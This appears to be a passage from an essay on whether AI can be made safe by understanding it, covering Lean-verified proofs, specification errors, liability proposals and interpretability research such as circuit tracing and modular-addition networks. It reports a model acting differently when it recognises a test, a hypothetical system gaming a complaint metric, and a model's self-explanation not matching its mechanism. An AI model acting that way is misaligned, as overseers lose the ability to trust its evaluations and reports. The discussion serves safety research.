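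The new focus has a good precedent. In an American military research programme, attackers spent a long time trying to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter, that ran on formally verified software. According to Ammann, the verified parts withstood the attacks. But the new focus is also a retreat from the idea's original scope, because a proof that an AI has written secure software doesn't establish what the AI will do next.

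### Trusting a proof without understanding its author

In mathematics, people can now check an AI's work on a scale that would have seemed absurd a few years ago. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's standard library of mathematics.) They applied four tests:

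1. The Lean statement had to match the real Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had examined carefully.
2. The code had to compile without errors, and dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code had to prove that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them and found that it did.
4. The proof had to be valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

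None of these tests involved Claude's weights or Alpöge's honesty. The checkers would have accepted the same file if a monkey had typed it.

Mathematicians didn't need to understand the proof either, and they knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before most of them had any idea why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks of both the original hypothesis and a version that covers a wider family of functions. He is also writing a guide for human readers, with help from AI. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proved outright.

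This works because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a simple checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can understand the checker and ignore how the AI found the proof. Once the proof is finished, nothing outside the file can make the theorem false.

### Why acting well is harder to check

The Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to specify. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that sets out the four tests, shows how easily a specification can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and someone might write it in Lean as

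∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

It looks right and compiles, but in Lean the natural numbers, ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This error is fairly harmless, because nobody could prove the statement. It would be worse to have a valid proof of a true statement that wasn't the one people cared about. In October 2026 OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers, and in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed so.

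Even in mathematics, some statements are very long. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. A rule against harming people would need definitions of harm, causation and many other terms, all of which people disagree about. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but to verify this they would have to read its beliefs, which brings back the original problem.

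They could also settle for something measurable, such as the number of complaints. Such a measure may track harm well until a powerful system starts to optimise it, perhaps by discouraging people from complaining.

Actions also have side effects. Even checking an AI-written proof on a computer can have them, so mathematicians take precautions. The Xena post describes running another huge AI-written proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, because code from an AI could in theory delete files. For the Riemann hypothesis, the final checks used an inert copy of the proof that couldn't run any malicious code. An assistant whose job is to send emails and move money can't be made inert and still do that job.

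Some practical tasks are more like mathematics. An engineer can state fairly precisely that a firewall must block certain traffic, or that nobody may log in to a machine without the right credentials. As long as people check the product properly, they can safely give jobs like these to an AI they don't understand, but not jobs like running a company or advising a government.

### When people understand a system and it still fails

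Lean's history shows that understanding a program doesn't make it safe. Lean relies on a small trusted component called the kernel, which experts wrote and had studied for years. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people had found very few bugs in it that could let a false proof through. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs, and the number found suddenly spiked. He hadn't seen an AI try to exploit one without being told to, but he and others decided that Lean needed a checker with a proof of its own correctness.

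Claude wrote a verified proof checker, called con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains how con-leche's proof eliminates programming mistakes in the checker itself. The proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, and con-leche could still go wrong if the software that compiles and runs it had a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into another programming language, Rust, so that the two versions were unlikely to share such a bug. This is good engineering, but it took months of expert attention to protect a program whose purpose everyone agrees on and which is vastly smaller than a mind would be.

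Designers may also be wrong about how much they understand. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in a draft of his chapter that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The warning also applies to people who build readable systems, where a lack of understanding is less obvious than it is with an opaque network.

A system that its makers understand completely can still have the wrong goal. Yudkowsky called this philosophical failure, and distinguished it from technical failure, in which the system doesn't work the way its makers think. For example, a hospital scheduler might come with a proof that it minimises average waiting time. It would schedule patients with short appointments first, and on busy days someone with a complicated illness might never reach the front of the queue. The proof is correct and the code is readable, but the hospital chose the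 wrong goal. If the scheduler could also preserve its goal through every rewrite, the wrong goal would persist.

A more damaging doubt is whether anyone could have built an AI that was both capable and readable. Deep Blue was superhuman at chess but useless at everything else, and Cyc, the hand-written database that Hanson admired, never became very capable. Even Stockfish's developers, who make one of the strongest chess programs, have replaced its hand-written method of evaluating positions with a trained network because the network plays better. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that one messy mind doesn't prove that all minds must be messy, and that a human brain that evolved for making handaxes can design nuclear reactors, which suggests that there are general principles to discover. They may well be right, but the principles might take a century to find, which would be too late to make today's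 systems safer.

### Knowledge that also speeds things up

If somebody found a clean theory of intelligence, engineers could use it to predict what an AI would do, but they or the AI could also use it to make the AI more intelligent. In Shulman's growth model, the theory would probably raise λ, the return on research. It would also remove one possible brake on self-improvement. An AI that cared about its goals would have a reason not to build a successor if it couldn't tell whether the successor would share them. With a reliable proof that its goals would survive rewriting, it could go ahead as fast as it liked.

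The first nuclear reactor shows how understanding a design can make it safe, although Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter used it to show how suddenly a process can run away. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942, and had calculated beforehand when the reaction would start to sustain itself. On average, each splitting atom caused 1.0006 others to split, so the power doubled about every two minutes and the team could shut the reactor down without hurrying. The physics that made this experiment safe also helped other people build a bomb within three years.

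Tools for checking AI have the same double use. Dalrymple said in the interview that leading AI companies want difficult new tasks to train their models on, and that ARIA's proof tools could supply them. A trusted proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. He called this a win-win, since better models would also make the tools more useful. This is good for safety if the extra ability goes mostly into proofs about software, but a model that learns to reason more rigorously will probably use the skill elsewhere too.

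This is the most serious objection to relying on understanding, but it is weaker than it was in 2008. People could then hope that ignorance would at least keep AI progress slow, but the acceleration METR measured suggests that ignorance no longer delays it much. A theory might still speed it up further, so it matters which parts people learn first. Better specifications of what people want, for instance, seem to help safety much more than they help anyone build a faster AI.

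### Hanson's alternative

Hanson never thought that safety depended mainly on reading minds. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he described a workshop where most of the experts agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he argued that this focus was too narrow. A person choosing a country to retire in would look for low prices, people she liked, and laws that protected her from robbery, rather than study a survey of its citizens' values. Hanson thought people should want much the same from robots. If robots used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, he argued, humans could live comfortably on their property in a world they barely understood.

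Nobody can read the mind of a banker or a surgeon, and a large firm is opaque even to its own directors. People deal with them anyway, because competitors offer an alternative and courts can punish fraud. An insurer can set a fair price for covering a young driver without knowing how his brain works, because it has data on many past crashes. If AI improves gradually and many builders stay close together in capability, the same institutions might contain a lot of bad behaviour, which would partly make up for losing the safety of an understood design.

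Readers of the post found two weak points. One noted that if engineers can build robots to value obedience to the law, they could presumably give them other values too. Hanson could answer that most people obey the law partly because they would suffer if they didn't, but that deterrent works only while somebody is strong enough to enforce the law. Another reader argued that a shared law must include effective ways to stop any one party from gaining centralised power. Here the law depends on how capability is distributed, because a project that pulled far ahead could ignore the courts.

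Liability has a similar limit. The blog Bayesian Investor discusses Hanson's later proposal of special liability rules for AI that rapidly becomes powerful. The blogger at first thought this would amount to a near-total ban on advanced AI, then came to see it as a modest improvement on such a ban, and suggested making the most ambitious labs insure against damages of $10 billion to $100 billion. Some such requirement seems necessary, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million. Insurance at the top of the suggested range would double that but still cover only 1% of the damage. No amount of insurance would help if the disaster killed the claimants or destroyed the courts.

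Institutions also need time to correct their mistakes. A lawsuit that takes two years would last two thousand subjective years for ems running a thousand times faster than people. Ordinary AI isn't moving that fast, but if a court takes two years to rule on a model's behavior, the model may no longer be in use.

People also have to be able to see the harm. A car crash is obvious, and an investigator can usually work out what happened. It would be much harder to notice an AI adviser that slightly favoured its maker's interests in millions of conversations, especially if competing advisers had inherited the same bias. Leaded petrol is a discouraging precedent. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and doctors warned about it almost at once, but regulators only began to phase it out in the 1970s. It did a little damage to nearly everyone, so few people could trace an injury to it. The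 law did eventually change, because the people harmed by leaded petrol were still in a position to change it.

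## How much can be understood after a system is built

A network's makers may not understand it when training ends, but they can study its parts afterwards. Working out how those parts produce its behaviour would recover some of the safety that understanding the design was meant to provide. Researchers have come close to fully explaining one very small network, which can only add, but they have explained only parts of how large language models work.

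### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small Transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 = 3. They used the 113 numbers from 0 to 112, which gave 12,769 possible addition problems. They trained the network on 30% of these, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

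The network had a little over 200,000 weights, and nobody had told it anything about clocks. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it placed the numbers on circles and added their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the method would work out 10 + 5 like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0.5 and −0.866 for 10, and −0.866 and 0.5 for 5.
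2. Combine the angles with two formulas from school trigonometry:
   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(0.5) = 0
   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (0.5)(0.5) = 1
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 mean 90°, which is 3 o'clock, so 3 scores 1. Its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.866, and 9 scores −1.

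With all 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. To separate the scores more clearly, the network uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart out of 113. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which wraps round to 17. On the 14-place circle, 25 is right beside 17 and scores 0.998, but on the 35-place circle it is almost opposite 17 and scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, 17 would get a total of 5 and 25 would get about 1.4.

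Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. It did much worse when they removed any one of the five circles from its output. When they kept only the five circles, its loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had only been adding error. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with simple formulas, each based on a single circle, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

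Understanding the method also let Nanda and colleagues see an ability forming before tests could detect it. The network first memorised its training examples, and for thousands of rounds it did badly on every other sum. Then its scores rose sharply, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The jump looks sudden from outside, but measuring the circles separately showed that the method had been growing steadily from about round 1,400 to round 9,400, while the test scores stayed flat. Nanda and colleagues saw this in hindsight, after identifying the five circles in the finished network, and they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come.

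A patient reader can follow the five circles, although nobody could follow all the multiplications inside even this network. So a trained network can have a description short enough for people to use, at least when its task is this simple.

### Three years of arguing about addition

The 2023 explanation had a gap. It described what went into the middle layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled the gap for a closely related network. They showed that its neurons approximately calculate an integral:

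∫ ReLU[cos(θ/2 + φ)] cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(θ − γ), with φ running from −π to π

Here θ is the angle of the sum, γ is the angle of a possible answer, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is the score from step 3, multiplied by a constant. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. Adding up the rectangles therefore gives roughly the right score.

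Yip and colleagues also proposed measuring how well someone understands a layer by how little work they need to check what it does. A person with no understanding has to run every possible input through it. Using the integral, the team could bound the layer's error from its weights, without running every input.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined whether similar networks all use the same method. It called the angle-adding method the Clock and reported that a slightly different network design led to another method, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints for 10 + 5, 11 + 4 and 1 + 2 all lie on one line through the centre, and that line represents the answer 3. Each other answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which slice of the circle contains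 the midpoint.

This fails for numbers on opposite sides. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The network gets around this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. With only one circle left in place, a Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

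Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, think researchers who have explained one network do not have to start again when the design changes slightly, because the method stays nearly the same. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had trained and found that both combined the numbers in nearly the same way, by adding their positions. They argue that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. If so, step 2 above is wrong about how the network gets to the combined angle, although the circles and the final scores are right.

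*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one method underneath, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders left when a number is divided by 3 and by 4 determine its place on a 12-hour clock. Research into why training settles on circles at all continued with *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

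Researchers agree about the circles, and their explanations have improved, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand large models. But several teams needed about three years to get this far with networks that do one kind of sum, and Chinchilla has about 300,000 times as many weights.

Large models don't always use the obvious method either. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Meta's Llama answers questions such as what time it is four hours after 18:00. Although hours repeat in a cycle, Llama uses its mechanism for ordinary base-10 addition. One group of six neurons roughly tracks the sum's remainder after division by 5.

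### How researchers find features

Most neurons in a language model are harder to interpret than those six. One neuron may respond to several unrelated subjects, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. They call the features sparse because only a few are active at a time.

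Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found features by training a second network to stand in for the model's neurons. The second network has to reproduce what the neurons put out while using as few features as possible, so its training minimises

Σ‖ŷ − y‖² + λS

where y is the neurons' real output in each layer and ŷ is the imitation. S increases with the number and strength of the active features, and λ sets how much that matters. If λ is too small, the imitation is accurate but uses too many features to read. If it is too large, only a few features are active but the imitation is poor. The team then names a feature by reading passages of text that activate it.

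For a particular prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows show which features influenced which others in producing the answer. Each arrow's strength is the activity of its source feature multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature had an activity of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature had a weight of 0.5, the arrow would add 2 to "say Austin". A researcher can trace the strongest arrows backwards from the answer, grouping features with similar meanings by hand.

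Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the ones that matter least. This typically cuts the number of features and other items in the graph tenfold, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of items and tens of thousands of arrows.

The graph describes the stand-in, which can differ from the real model. When Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest stand-in for a small research model, its most likely next token matched the model's on 50% of prompts. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each point, and doesn't explain why it draws on them.

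In brain emulation terms, the corrected stand-in might only be a simulation, because it could produce the original model's outputs through different internal causes. The researchers therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

### What Claude does when it adds

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They began with a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The graph showed one route from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, alongside a shortcut, so the model had apparently not just memorised the answer. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland,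 the model answered "Sacramento".

Getting the model to produce the capital of California on request is better evidence than damaging the model and watching it fail. Almost any mechanism will fail if someone breaks enough of it, but few would produce a specific answer on request.

The team also gave the model the first line of a rhyme, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and altering them changed how the line ended. So a model that produces one token at a time can still prepare for a word it hasn't reached. The researchers found features like these in about half the poems they examined.

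Their arithmetic example was 36 + 59. Some features estimated the answer as somewhere in the low nineties. Others used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

Claude may not have been lying. It learned to add by being rewarded for correct answers, and it learned to explain addition by predicting explanations that people had written. Nothing in this training required its explanation to match the method it used. People can also give sincere but wrong accounts of how they reached a decision, so asking an em how its mind works would have a similar weakness.

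Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, chosen partly because the tools worked on them, and even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic's plain-language post on the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that the developers of these models don't understand how the models do most of what they do.

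### Why two laboratories changed their aims

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published poor results for sparse autoencoders, a related tool that rewrites a model's internal activity as a short list of features. The team had tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight and adds up the results, did better, including on kinds of request that were not in its training examples. The team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders.

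A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI and said he would bet strongly that researchers could have one within five to ten years. But he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so interpretability might come too late. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. In May 2025 Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* announced free tools that let outsiders draw attribution graphs for open-weight models, and repeated his view that understanding lags far behind capability.

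Google DeepMind's team went further that December. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, with measurable tests of progress. Neel Nanda, who had done most of the work on the addition network, led the team.

Nanda began a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The researchers hadn't explained how the model recognised tests or decided what to do, but they had learned that its good scores slightly overstated how well it behaved, which somebody deciding whether to release it would want to know.

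Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team's main aim used to be to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. It helps investigate cases where AI systems have behaved badly, including incidents that affected real people. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey argues that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people will increasingly need to inspect the models' internal activity directly.

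One of the team's newer tools, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. It averages, over many texts, how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activity into groups and mostly discards those that give poor readings. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. A tool like this can show that a concept is present, but not how the model arrived at it or everything the model will do with it.

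The two teams best placed to pursue full understanding have both given it lower priority, which suggests that it isn't close. These changes don't prove that it is impossible, since both teams had urgent problems to deal with, and detecting a few known concepts can be useful without understanding the whole system. But such detection falls far short of what an understood design was meant to offer.

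### Neuroscientists and a microchip

Shulman expected people to learn exactly how minds work by experimenting on brain emulations. Neuroscientists could read every synapse in an emulation, change any of them, and run the same moment again, which is far better access than they have now. Researchers already have this kind of access to trained networks, and the results so far suggest that it isn't enough to learn exactly how a system works.

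In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Atari video game console. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so the methods' results could be checked against a correct answer. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour.

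They first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study what patients can no longer do after brain damage. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the rest affected some games but not others. Each of these transistors is a simple switch that did a small job one game needed and another didn't, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them was specifically for Donkey Kong.

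Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixels on the screen. Some transistors' activity closely matched the brightness, although those transistors had no direct role in controlling it. Other standard techniques found patterns in the chip's activity, including some that reflected real signals such as its clock. An engineer would explain the chip by describing how it fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, but none of these techniques revealed that process.

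Neuroscientists could fairly object to comparing a chip to a brain. Brains tolerate the loss of single cells much better than chips tolerate the loss of single transistors. Neuroscientists also design experiments around particular hypotheses, instead of applying every technique and hoping an explanation appears. They might have done better by running simple programs on the chip instead of video games.

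The complaint about hypotheses also suggests why the addition network was easier to explain. Nanda and colleagues removed parts of it too, but they had a formula for what each part should contribute. Swapping Texas for California was a similar test. Access to every weight makes such experiments possible, but somebody still has to think of the right description to test. The list of 3,510 transistors didn't contain one, and neither would a list of a hundred trillion synapses.

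### What people use in the meantime

Developers can oversee their models without waiting for interpretability. They can test behaviour, but tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include, and in October 2026 OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' conduct. People can also read the reasoning that many models write down as they work, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening.

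Both substitutes were available so early because neither requires understanding a network's internal organisation. They are still worth having, since a test can expose a fault that nobody would have found in the weights. But they are weakest when a model is given unfamiliar input or reasons without writing out its steps, which is when an explanation of its internals would be most useful.

### Is understanding catching up?

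People understand trained networks much better than they did in 2022, but their understanding doesn't appear to be catching up with what the networks can do. The best-explained network still does only modular addition. The best-known study of a commercial model gave insight on a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and the model was small and already five months old. Twenty months later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, in a proof that Lean's checkers accepted. By then, the two interpretability teams had adopted less ambitious goals.

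This comparison is crude, because nobody measures understanding on a scale comparable to those used for capability. The share of prompts for which researchers find an explanation satisfying is not an adequate measure, because they choose the prompts and decide what counts as satisfying.

A more objective measure would be how well a model still works when a readable substitute replaces some of its parts. In 2024 OpenAI researchers passed some of GPT-4's internal activity through a sparse autoencoder and estimated that GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Researchers can compare such results from year to year. But a substitute could match the original outputs perfectly and still have millions of features that nobody had examined.

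Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and ask other people to find it, so that, as with the microchip, somebody knows the correct answer. Amodei's essay describes an experiment in which several teams found the planted flaw, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises naturally, and knowing that there is a flaw to find gives a team an advantage.

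The most direct measurement would be a prediction contest. One group of researchers would see only a model's past behaviour, and another group would also have access to its internals. Both would predict what the model will do in situations that neither has tried. If the first group is wrong in a fraction *b* of cases and the second in a fraction *i*, the value of looking inside is

G = (b − i)/b

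If the group without access to the internals is wrong 20% of the time and the group with access is wrong 15% of the time, G is 0.25, because access has removed a quarter of the errors. The organisers would repeat the contest on each leading model soon after its release, with the same number of working hours each time. If *i* fell from one generation to the next and G rose, understanding would be catching up. If researchers did better only on old models, they would be learning but still falling behind.

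The choice of situations would matter as much as the score. A method that explained a model's behavior on a quarter of ordinary requests might explain none of its behavior on the rare requests where it could do serious harm, so the contest would need to include many of these rare requests and test them in a safe environment.
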